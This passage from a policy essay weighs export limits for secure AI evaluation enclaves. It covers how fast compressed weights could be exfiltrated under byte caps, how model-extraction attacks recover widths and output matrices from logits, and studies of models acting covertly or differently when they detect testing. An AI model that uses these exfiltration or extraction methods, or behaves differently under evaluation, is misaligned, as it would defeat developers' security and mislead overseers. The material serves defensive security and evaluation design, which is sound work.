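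The ICML paper recommends a limited pilot facility, and OpenMined and Pour Demain included a proposal for a European pilot in the programme of a Brussels event in November 2026. *A Blueprint for a Secure EU AI Audit Ecosystem* proposes starting with voluntary pilots and making audits by accredited outsiders mandatory once the pilots show that they are feasible. It also proposes legal protection for trade secrets and a body to certify auditors, so that an evaluator who misused an export would face consequences.

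## The case for limiting the volume of outgoing data

A reviewer trying to tell a probe from a column of a weight matrix will sometimes get it wrong. Supporters of a volume limit would cap the number of bytes that can leave the enclave, so that the safety of the weights doesn't depend on that judgment. Some of those bytes might still be stolen weights, but a thief would need a long time to collect a whole model at that rate. Honest researchers mostly export scores, text and small files, so a cap would rarely delay them.

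Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) is an early full statement of the argument. An intruder can copy most secrets, such as emails or source code, in seconds, but model weights are so large that a limit on uploads could protect them even if the intruder controlled every server behind it. Greenblatt imagines a data centre with a single entrance and outbound cables that physically cannot carry data faster than the limit allows. Splitters on the cables would feed several independent monitors, some built by unusual manufacturing processes in case the standard hardware contained a backdoor. Greenblatt gave such limits a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

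The main doubt about capping outgoing data was that a company cannot set the cap below the amount of text it sells. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, Carrell et al., 2026) estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces 1 terabyte (TB, or 1,000 GB) of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap high enough for that traffic would let a thief export the whole model in about a day. An enclave used only for research has no customers, so its cap can be far lower.

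### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

Anthropic introduced preliminary egress controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them as more experimental than the company's other new security measures, many of which followed established practice. Unusually heavy outbound traffic can reveal a theft in progress, and security systems can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits on outbound traffic over time, until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would struggle to remove the weights before someone noticed. Installing the controls had already required the company to find out what data was leaving its systems.

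Anthropic's 2025 protections were meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. A researcher whose code runs in an enclave is in much the same position, so the protections are weak evidence that a cap on outgoing data would stop a dishonest researcher.

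Anthropic called the controls a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. In May 2026 its Frontier Safety Roadmap reported doubts that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, but these lacked matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". The public roadmap, which is partly redacted, gives no figure for an egress cap.

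The SL5 draft standard of March 2026 has a more detailed rule, control SC-7(10). Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware that limits the outbound flow from each enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the theft. Developers would set the rate based on the model's size and the attackers they expect, so that theft would be infeasible within an "acceptable" time. The control doesn't specify a rate or a time. It also calls for monitoring and regular tests in which the developer tries to get data out.

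The rule depends on protected models being "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they are not, the developer needs other controls. A secret adapter for a public model would be too small to meet this condition. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that one team's ordinary use of a model sends out about 0.7 GB a day. At that rate, an adapter of 10 to 200 MB could leave in about 20 minutes to 8 hours.

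Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by processing results inside the enclave, for example by combining them or removing a model's chain of thought. A researcher who only needs the total loses little when results are combined, but removing the chain of thought could deprive her of the main evidence of evaluation awareness. She would then have to analyse the reasoning inside the enclave and export only the passages that matter.

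### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs is

*T* = *M* / (*c* × *r*),

where *M* is the size of the model, *c* is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and *r* is the permitted rate. This assumes that the thief uses the whole allowance. A thief who had to hide the data inside genuine results would need longer.

A thief can compress model weights more than ordinary users do, because a thief can tolerate a copy that is slow to unpack and needs repair. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that methods for everyday use shrink models up to 4-fold without much loss. Their own method reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight. After some further training, the restored model lost only 1.6 per cent in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They call this 16-fold compression, although going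 from 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold. They also project that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, because its compressed weights stayed close to the originals, but the quality of a model restored from so small a file is unknown.

For the 140 GB example model, the formula gives these times:

| Compression | Size to steal | At 1 GB a day | At 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 140 GB | 140 days | 14 days |
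| 4-fold, in everyday use | 35 GB | 35 days | 3.5 days |
| 14-fold, tested on a small model | 10 GB | 10 days | 1 day |
| 160-fold, projected | 0.9 GB | 21 hours | 2 hours |

If an attacker can compress the weights 14-fold, a cap that appears to delay their theft by nearly five months may delay it by only ten days. To get a full year's delay against that compression, a developer would have to limit the enclave's outgoing data to about 27 MB a day.

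Larger models are easier to protect this way. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) calculated that exporting 2 TB of weights, the size he gave for GPT-4, would take 2,000 days at 1 GB a day. With 14-fold compression, it would take 143 days. Today's strongest models may be at least as large. A reader's comment on *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* quotes a February 2026 Anthropic report that mentions "multi-terabyte model weights".

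Some legitimate exports are also very large. If the researcher studying evaluation awareness wanted to share the activations from all 80 layers of the example model for 10,000 tokens of text, the file would be 13 GB. At 1 GB a day, that would use the whole enclave's allowance for 13 days. One day's allowance would cover 763 tokens, or about a page and a half of text. A sparse autoencoder for a single layer, with 16 directions for each of the layer's 8,192 numbers, would be 4.3 GB and use more than four days' allowance.

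The developer could make an exception for the 13 GB of activations, but a thief could fit the whole model into 10 GB at 14-fold compression. Whoever approved the exception would have to be sure what the file contained, and the cap was meant to make that judgment unnecessary. The SL5 draft requires transfers above the limit to travel on encrypted physical media, which makes them slower and easier to supervise but doesn't show whether the contents are safe.

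Greenblatt's alternative is to have researchers work on machines next to the data centre, with a second upload limit between those machines and the outside world. A colleague could try a different probe on the activations there without anyone exporting the 13 GB file. This would help approved colleagues, but not a critic whom the developer had refused to admit.

### Fast, intermediate and slow leaks

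The delay needed depends on what the developer can do with the time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three speeds of leak. A fast leak finishes before anyone can intervene. An intermediate leak takes days or weeks, which gives a security team a chance to notice and stop it. A slow leak takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value.

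The paper's example of a fast leak is an attacker who takes over 10,000 servers and sends one ten-thousandth of the weights from each, which is only 14 MB per server for the example model. If each server had its own cap of 1 GB a day, the theft would take about 20 minutes. The cap therefore has to cover the enclave's total traffic. The same applies to user accounts, since 140 dishonest researchers, each allowed 1 GB a day, could remove the uncompressed model in one day.

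Slowing a theft helps most when the developer is also trying to detect it. Brown and colleagues use a simple model in which the developer has the same chance *p* of detecting a theft each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1 per cent, a thief who needs 140 days succeeds about 24 per cent of the time, while one who needs 10 days succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Real detection is less regular, but the calculation shows why a cap of 1 GB a day needs good monitoring.

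How much a slow leak matters depends partly on how quickly the weights lose value. One measure of this is how soon anyone can download an equally good model for free. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on a common index of test scores. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Other major open-weight releases since 2024 were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out.

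Kimi K3.1 Pro became free to download 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 was released. A thief who began copying Fable 5.1 on its release day would finish 54 days before then if the copying took 10 days, but 76 days after if it took 140. By this measure, a cap on outgoing data that made a theft take six months would leave most stolen general-purpose models with little value to the thief.

The lag varies between abilities, however. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Barry finds that the lag in cybersecurity is much longer than the average. Someone who wanted a model for hacking could wait 140 days and still be a month or more ahead of users of open models.

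Unreleased models may keep their value longer still. Raschka's comparison starts when a closed model becomes publicly available, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, a thief who steals it at the start gains those four months on top of the lag after release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had developed an unreleased model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5.

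Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable future models to get their value from automating AI research inside the company. A rival who stole one could use it to build a better model, and would keep that benefit after the stolen weights were out of date. A cap on outgoing data for such a model should therefore assume that its weights will be useful for years, even if public models become obsolete in months.

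### From a byte rate to a project budget

A daily limit does not cap a project's total exports. At 1 GB a day, a 90-day project could export 90 GB, enough for nine copies of the example model at 14-fold compression. An information budget caps the total instead. If that cap is smaller than the most compressed usable copy of the weights, the project cannot export the whole model, however long it lasts.

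The SL5 draft has no rule for individual projects, but its reasoning about model size suggests one. The developer estimates the size of the smallest usable copy, *M*/*c*, decides what fraction *f* of it all exports together may reach, and divides the result among *n* projects:

*B* = *f* × *M* / (*c* × *n*).

Suppose a developer allows a tenth of the smallest copy and expects ten projects. With 14-fold compression, each project receives 100 MB. If the developer plans for the projected 160-fold compression, each receives about 9 MB. A project could spend its whole budget on any one of the following:

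| Export | With 100 MB | With 9 MB |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of 500 tokens | 94,000 | 8,500 |
| Probes for one layer | 6,100 | 550 |
| Rank-16 adapters for one matrix | 190 | 17 |
| Tokens with activations from all layers | 76 | 6 |

The researcher's probe, its accuracy and a thousand of the model's answers total little more than 1 MB, so she could export them under either budget. The 4.3 GB sparse autoencoder is 43 times the size of the larger budget. A volume limit thus leaves researchers ample room to report a finding but severely restricts sharing the materials behind it.

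Budgets do not replace the daily cap, because a thief with ten accounts could use up ten budgets in an afternoon. The enclave can enforce both without much inconvenience to researchers. They often export nothing for weeks and then need several files at once, so the enclave could let unused allowance build up to a fixed maximum. At 27 MB a day, a project would accumulate 100 MB in four days if no other project used the bandwidth.

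Exports have to count toward a total for the model as well as one for the project. Otherwise a researcher could finish one project, open another and receive a new 100 MB allowance. A new version of the model should not automatically reset the model's total either, since a lightly updated model shares most of its information with the old one.

The enclave's operators also have to decide how to measure each file. A thousand yes-or-no results contain at most 1,000 bits, but a spreadsheet holding them could be several kilobytes. Counting the whole spreadsheet against the export limit would use far more of the limit than the results need, but counting only the results would leave room for hidden data in the rest of the file. Exporting the results in a fixed format and rebuilding the spreadsheet outside avoids both problems. Text can also be compressed. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*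 reports that specially trained language models losslessly compressed real chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their size, so a researcher could export about ten times as many answers under the same limit.

The developer is the obvious party to set *B* because it knows how large its model is and which attackers it fears. But it also has an interest in the outcome of an audit. It could set a very low budget, cite security as the reason, and leave an evaluator with too little evidence to support an embarrassing finding. The evaluator would struggle to challenge the figure because the size of the weights may be secret, and publishing the calculation could reveal it. Anyone told that a cap of 27 MB a day delays a theft by a year at 14-fold compression could multiply 27 MB by 365 and then by 14 to get about 140 GB.

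It would be sensible for the developer to set each model's total export budget and for researchers to choose how to use their share. Complaints would go to an outside body that could see, in confidence, how the total was calculated, as Casper and colleagues' proposal for an adjudicator would allow. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on the access that embedded outside evaluators need, and export budgets would fit well in it.

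### Outputs worth stealing

The main objection is that a cap based on the size of the weights does little against distillation. At 1 GB a day, someone copying the model could export about 940,000 answers of 500 tokens each day. Experiments would have to establish how many answers a good copy needs. But a limit on bytes does not distinguish a million answers chosen to teach another model from a million routine test results.

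Thiergart and colleagues' draft lists a model's outputs among the assets that developers must protect, because an adversary could use them "to distill or reverse engineer" the model. But SC-7(10) specifically targets weight theft, and a developer could satisfy it while exporting enough text to train a rival's model. Its hardware limit also sits between the enclave and the rest of the developer's isolated network. An outside researcher's results would have to cross a second boundary to reach the public, and the developer would need a separate rule for that boundary.

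This weakness may matter little for a model already on sale, since someone trying to copy it can buy its answers through ordinary accounts. For an unreleased model, the enclave may be the only place where an outsider can get answers. The developer would then need both a limit on bytes and a query budget, which caps the requests each researcher can make or the answer tokens they can receive.

Small secrets, such as the model's width or a prompt that defeats its safeguards, are even harder to protect by limiting volume, because any cap that lets a researcher report something useful would also let these out. Greenblatt adds that an intruder could leave the weights in place and run the model unsupervised in the hacked data centre. Greenblatt thinks this would probably be considerably less bad than losing the weights, but could still cause huge problems.

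## The case for letting researchers export what others need to check their work

Agreed results, fixed interfaces and volume limits protect the weights, but they can leave people outside the enclave unable to check a researcher's conclusions. If a developer announces that its model is safe, and an evaluator agrees but can't show anyone why, the public still has to take both at their word. Supporters of generous exports think researchers should be able to take out whatever a sceptical colleague would ask for, such as prompts, transcripts, probes and sometimes activations.

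Much of the argument comes from Casper and colleagues, although they wrote mainly about what auditors may examine. They argue that readers can't interpret an audit without knowing the auditors' access and methods, and that a weak audit can do harm by giving regulators false confidence and helping a careless developer look responsible. They also warn that early practices tend to persist. As far as the public knew in early 2024, every outside audit of the leading closed models had been black-box, and that could easily have become the standard. Similarly, if the first enclaves let researchers export only scores, later rules may treat that as normal.

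In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to evaluators who work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. They argue that saying only that a review took place could create a false sense of security. They recommend publishing, at least every quarter, a report that sets out the evidence, so that readers can tell well-supported conclusions from tentative ones.

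### What a sceptic would ask for

Others can check some findings with hardly any exports. If a researcher discovers that a commercial model gives the wrong dose for a common drug, she can publish the question, and anyone with an account can ask it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because auditors can easily query a model repeatedly. It also argues that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice, but that claim looks weaker now that some models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test.

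Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then acted covertly. The rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they removed passages about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. Repeating the experiment requires rewriting the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't allow.

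Evaluation awareness is even harder to check when the model doesn't state it in the text. Apollo Research reports that Anthropic looked for unstated awareness in Mythos Preview with probes and a tool that translates activations into sentences. Anthropic found it at a rate of 6.5 per cent, compared with 0.8 per cent for stated awareness. A critic who received every transcript but no activations could confirm only the 0.8 per cent figure.

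Researchers need to show the most material when they claim that something is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can defend the model only by collecting even-handed answers. With its activations, she could train classifiers to detect whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal. If they all failed, she would have stronger evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. But that evidence depends on which classifiers she tried, and a critic with the activations might build a better one and find a signal she missed.

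The researcher studying evaluation awareness faces the same problem. A colleague who had only her probe and its scores couldn't tell whether the probe detects tests or just formal wording. To investigate that, he would want the 164 MB of activations she trained it on, which is more than a 100 MB project budget allows. Even with the activations, he could reanalyse only the 10,000 tokens she had chosen. He would have to run the model to try the probe on new sentences, so some checks require a second person in the enclave no matter how much the rules let researchers export.

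### What the access proposals say about exports

Recent proposals for outside evaluation are much more specific about what researchers may use than about what they may take away. Apollo Research asks for access to raw chains of thought, intermediate activations, fine-tuning and versions of the model with reduced safeguards. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to do whatever the developer's own evaluators can, such as suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Equal access would not settle what outsiders may export, since a developer is unlikely to let its own staff publish a model's activations. On security, Apollo Research suggests only that sensitive work could take place in isolated environments. It proposes no rules for exporting, keeping or publishing the results.

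The three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed in January 2026 leave a similar gap. AL1 gives evaluators the model's text, including its raw chain of thought and answers from versions without safety training. AL2 adds fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and AL3 adds full access to activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues think that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks and that companies could offer it today. They worry more about AL3, because activations and gradients could help an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model.

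These judgments concern access under safeguards, such as an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, so they don't imply that AL2 files are safe to hand out. Charnock and colleagues' warning about leaked knowledge of a classifier's weak spots extends to an evaluator's fine-tuning data. The boundaries between the levels also vary. Hurel and colleagues, for example, put the raw chain of thought in AL2 rather than AL1.

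On its web page for a report by Hurel and colleagues, RUSI advises readers, "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation". The report, from a project that Google supported, lists safeguards that are stricter than this suggests. They include environments that allow no exports and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data, both to prevent model theft, and a ban on "distillation-style" logging to prevent copying of the model's abilities. Yet the report also calls for evaluators to have policies for storing, moving and keeping transcripts, which makes sense only if some transcripts leave the environment. Evaluators who discovered a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within an agreed number of hours.

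Destroying data protects the developer but makes findings harder to check later. Suppose an evaluator clears a model and deletes her transcripts, and a year later the model causes an accident. Nobody could tell whether she had missed a warning sign. Keeping a sealed copy inside the enclave would solve this without any export. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions a related option, in which evaluators place their notes in escrow.

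The same paper makes what may be the best argument against generous exports, which is that a developer that restricts copies leaving the building can be more permissive inside it. A developer that expected researchers to publish every activation they recorded would probably let them record fewer. The paper cites American patent cases, where reviewers read a company's source code on its secured computers and take no copies. The code still gets hostile scrutiny because the reviewers work for the other side. An enclave could allow similar scrutiny if the developer had to admit critics as well as researchers it had chosen. Without that requirement, exports may be a critic's only way to see the evidence.

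### The comparison with public access

Developers already send huge amounts of model output to customers. The very rough estimate quoted earlier for OpenAI was 1 TB a day. A researcher who exported a thousand answers of 500 tokens, or about 1 MB, would add a millionth to that day's total. She has also passed vetting and signed a contract, which most customers have not, so it seems odd to restrict her exports more tightly than the answers customers receive. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors of passing know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

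The comparison works only if recipients could already have obtained the same thing. That depends on the export:

| Export | Can the public already get it? | Does the comparison support exporting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from a model on sale | Yes | Yes |
| Answers from an unreleased model | No | Only after release |
| Answers from a version without safeguards | No | No |
| Log-probabilities | From some models | Only for those models |
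| A fine-tuned adapter | Some customers can train and use one but not download it | For its answers, not the file |
| Activations and gradients | No | No |

Hurel and colleagues' risk ratings fit this pattern fairly well. They rate querying a model among the types of access with the lowest overall risk, and they rate the risk of theft from reading its internals as high. But they still rate querying as a medium risk for theft, because of distillation, and a high risk for defeating safeguards.

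The third row matters most for safety testing. Evaluators want versions without safeguards because a refusal can hide what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues include these versions in AL1, their lowest access level, so even low-level access can produce very sensitive exports. One answer of about 1 KB containing working instructions for a pathogen could do more damage than a million ordinary answers.

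The comparison also fails for prompts that a researcher finds with the model's gradients, even though any customer could type them. Casper and colleagues write that such prompts often look like gibberish to people and that black-box searches would be very unlikely to find them.

Vetting gives the developer some reason to trust the researcher, but the researcher wants to export her evidence so that other people can check it. Once she publishes it, unvetted people have it too. For material that the public cannot already get, vetting helps only if the files stay with vetted people. For example, the researcher could share activations with two named reviewers who had signed the same contract.

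The comparison is therefore a good argument for releasing ordinary answers from a commercially available model, at least in the quantities that evaluators normally need. Supporters of exporting activations or gradients have to show instead that the scientific benefit justifies a new risk, or that the particular files reveal little.

### Legal duties in Europe and Illinois

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, signatories can claim an exemption if their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies,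 or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining it precisely. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels match the standards it mentions: AL1 is "best practice", AL2 "the state of the art", and AL3 "more innovative". They also read the code as giving evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. For monitoring after release, signatories to the code must give outside evaluators the model's chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards.

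The provisions that Charnock and colleagues discuss cover access, information and time, but none specifies which files an evaluator may take away. An evaluator could argue that access is not "appropriate" if she has to leave her evidence behind. The developer could reply that it is appropriate because the evidence stays in the enclave.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and whether its internal controls work. The audit report must explain each failure to comply and recommend improvements. The audit tests the company more than the model, so an auditor may need the company's documents and records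 more often than the model's activations.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published, but may impose its own security and confidentiality protocols. The auditor therefore has a right to see the evidence, but the developer has considerable power to decide whether copies may leave. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a more limited duty to the public, which is to publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days.

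According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the developer must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the law gives no state body an explicit right to obtain these reports, so a state official who came to doubt an audit years later might have no clear power to read the full version.

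## How much of the weights can be recovered from model outputs

The four views on exports disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how much ordinary outputs reveal about the weights. If a rival can work out the weights from a file of scores, a developer has good reason to keep that file in the enclave. Since at least 2016, researchers have tested this risk with extraction attacks, which recover a model's parameters or architecture from its answers to queries.

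### Exact recovery of small models

The first targets were very simple. A logistic regression model takes a list of *d* numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability *p*. Anyone who sees *p* can reverse the last step:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + *β*.

Each answer is therefore one equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 answers are normally enough to solve for all of them. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied two such models on Amazon's machine-learning service, one with 650 queries in 70 seconds and the other with 1,485 queries in 149 seconds. They had trained the originals themselves, as stand-ins for customers' models. Returning only the predicted category, without probabilities, slowed the attacks but did not prevent them, though for some types of model they needed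 up to 100 times as many queries.

Neural networks are harder to copy because they perform many steps in a row. But in one common design, called ReLU, each unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The whole network is then made up of linear pieces, and an attacker can work out the weights from the places where the pieces meet. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used this to recover a network of 100,000 weights in under an hour, with about 3 million queries. The copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than 2⁻²⁵, or about 0.00000003.

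*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) raised the size of the recovered network to about 1.2 million weights. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) recovered about a million weights using only the network's predicted categories, though only as a proof of concept. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) argued that the number of queries this attack needs can grow exponentially with the network's depth. The method has since become several orders of magnitude faster, but *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) still tested it on small networks such as LeNet-5, an early image classifier.

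*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why these methods do not carry over to large language models. The attacks rely on making tiny changes to the input, which is possible with pixels but not with words. Language models also contain parts that the attacks cannot handle, such as attention, and usually do not use ReLU. They are also far bigger. The example model has nearly 60,000 times as many weights as the 2023 network.

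### The last layer of a language model

Carlini and colleagues instead attacked a language model's final step, which is much simpler than the rest. By then the model has turned the text into a hidden vector *h*, a list of numbers as long as the model is wide. It multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits:

*z* = *Wh*.

A toy model with a width of 2 and a five-token vocabulary shows why this is a weakness. The table gives its matrix and its logits for three prompts.

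| Token | Row of *W* | Prompt 1, *h* = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, *h* = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, *h* = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 15 |
| E | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0 |

An outsider sees only the five logits for each prompt. The logits for prompt 3 equal those for prompt 2 plus twice those for prompt 1. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns, because every hidden vector is a mixture of (1, 2) and (3, 1). So however many prompts the outsider tries, only two columns are independent. The number of independent columns is called the rank, and here it equals the model's width.

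The first two columns also reveal most of *W*. Side by side, they equal *WG*, where *G* is a 2-by-2 matrix made of the first two hidden vectors. The outsider does not know *G* and cannot work it out. A model that had those two columns as its matrix, and (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) as its hidden vectors, would produce exactly the same logits. Carlini and colleagues proved that an attacker who sees only a transformer's outputs can never recover *W* exactly. (Transformers are the usual design for language models.)

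In a real model, small rounding errors keep the lists of logits from being exact mixtures of one another. To estimate the model's width, the outsider therefore calculates singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction, and looks for a sudden drop. In tests on public models, Carlini and colleagues estimated the width of LLaMA 65B to within 2 of the true value, 8,192. Their estimate was notably off only for GPT-2 Small, at 757 instead of 768, because that model barely uses 11 of its dimensions.

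For the example model, an outsider would need the full logits for 8,192 prompts, which total 2.1 GB at 256 KB per prompt. The matrix *W* has 128,000 rows of 8,192 weights, which is also 2.1 GB, so the attack does no better than the counting rule allows. The unknown *G* has 67 million entries, 6.4 per cent as many as *W*. *W* contains only 1.5 per cent of the model's weights.

Finding the width alone takes much less data, because the outsider can ignore most of the vocabulary. Slightly more than 8,192 prompts are enough, with logits for slightly more than 8,192 tokens on each. That is about 134 MB, which exceeds a project budget of 100 MB. A dishonest researcher whose code could read the model's settings would not need this attack, since she could write the width in 14 bits. The attack still matters because a file of logits looks like an ordinary research result.

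### The attacks on commercial models

At the start of 2024, OpenAI's service returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens instead of full logits, but it let customers add a bias to any token's logit. A large enough bias moved a token into the top five, where the customer could see its log-probability. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the complete list of logits by combining many requests. With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models.

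| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues extracted the matrices of only the two oldest models, to protect the other models' weights, and deleted the data afterwards. After they corrected for the unknown *G*, the typical error in an extracted weight was less than 0.001. In their tests on public models, random weights gave an error of about 0.02.

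Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024). For less than $1,000 they collected nearly 6,000 lists of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. Carlini and colleagues kept the real figure private at OpenAI's request, so the public cannot check the guess.

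Finlayson and colleagues thought that the leak did more good than harm, because customers could use it to audit providers. The lists of logits that a model can produce act as its signature. If a provider's logits change but still fit the old signature, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the signature changes too, the provider has probably retrained or replaced the whole model. An evaluator could use the same test to check that the model in an enclave is the one on sale, if the public service returned enough scores.

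OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers have since stopped accepting logit biases and reveal the log-probability of only the token the model picks.

### What current interfaces still reveal

Even these restricted interfaces reveal something about a model's architecture. Ellis and colleagues estimated the width of 32 public models from single log-probabilities, and their depth and number of weights from their response times. The width estimates were off by 23 per cent on average, and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion weights, the estimates of depth and number of weights were off by about 50 per cent.

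An error of 23 per cent would put the example model's width anywhere between about 6,300 and 10,100, which would not help a rival much. The attack also used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method, with a median of about 400 billion per model, which would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. The timing part of the attack costs far less, but an enclave can defeat it by releasing results on a fixed schedule.

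Services that still accept biases can also expose exact logits, even if they return only the chosen token, as Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*. Log-probabilities reveal only the differences between logits, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the computer rounds the sum of a logit and a bias, and the rounding depends on how large the numbers are. Chen and Gong used this to recover the whole output matrix of a small model, with a width of 64 and a vocabulary of 512 tokens, up to the usual unknown *G*. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias removed this leak without changing which tokens the model chose. The subtraction does not hide the differences between logits, which were all that the 2024 attacks needed.

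### Limiting scores without ruining measurements

The limit that would hinder most researchers least is allowing them to export scores only for a short, fixed list of tokens. A table of logits for four tokens has a rank of at most 4, regardless of the model's width or the number of prompts. A researcher grading a multiple-choice test needs only the logits for A, B, C and D, which take up 8 KB for 1,000 questions. Dishonest researchers could find the example model's width only by pooling lists that cover more than 8,192 different tokens for the same prompts. The developer can prevent this by counting the tokens released across all projects.

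Releasing the probabilities of the top few tokens is worse for both security and research than releasing those of a fixed list. The top five tokens differ from prompt to prompt, so over many prompts they cover more and more of the vocabulary. They also leave out rare events. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply to a request for malware with "Sure". That token would probably not be in the top five, yet the model would start this way about 100 times in a million such requests. A researcher who had put "Sure" on a fixed list would see its probability and notice the risk.

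Removing logit adjustment blocks the cheapest way to recover hidden scores, but researchers and customers use the feature to control what a model writes. For example, an evaluator might suppress the words that usually begin a refusal. Carlini and colleagues suggest a block-list, which lets users forbid tokens but not otherwise adjust their scores. They also suggest refusing requests that combine logit adjustment with log-probabilities, which would make their attack about ten times more expensive.

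A query budget works if it stays below the model's width. From the full logits for 1,000 prompts, an outsider can learn only that the width is at least 1,000. But a researcher with that budget could not run a 10,000-question benchmark that needs full logits, and several researchers could pool their budgets to exceed the width. The developer also has to choose the budget without reference to the true width, or the budget becomes a clue to it.

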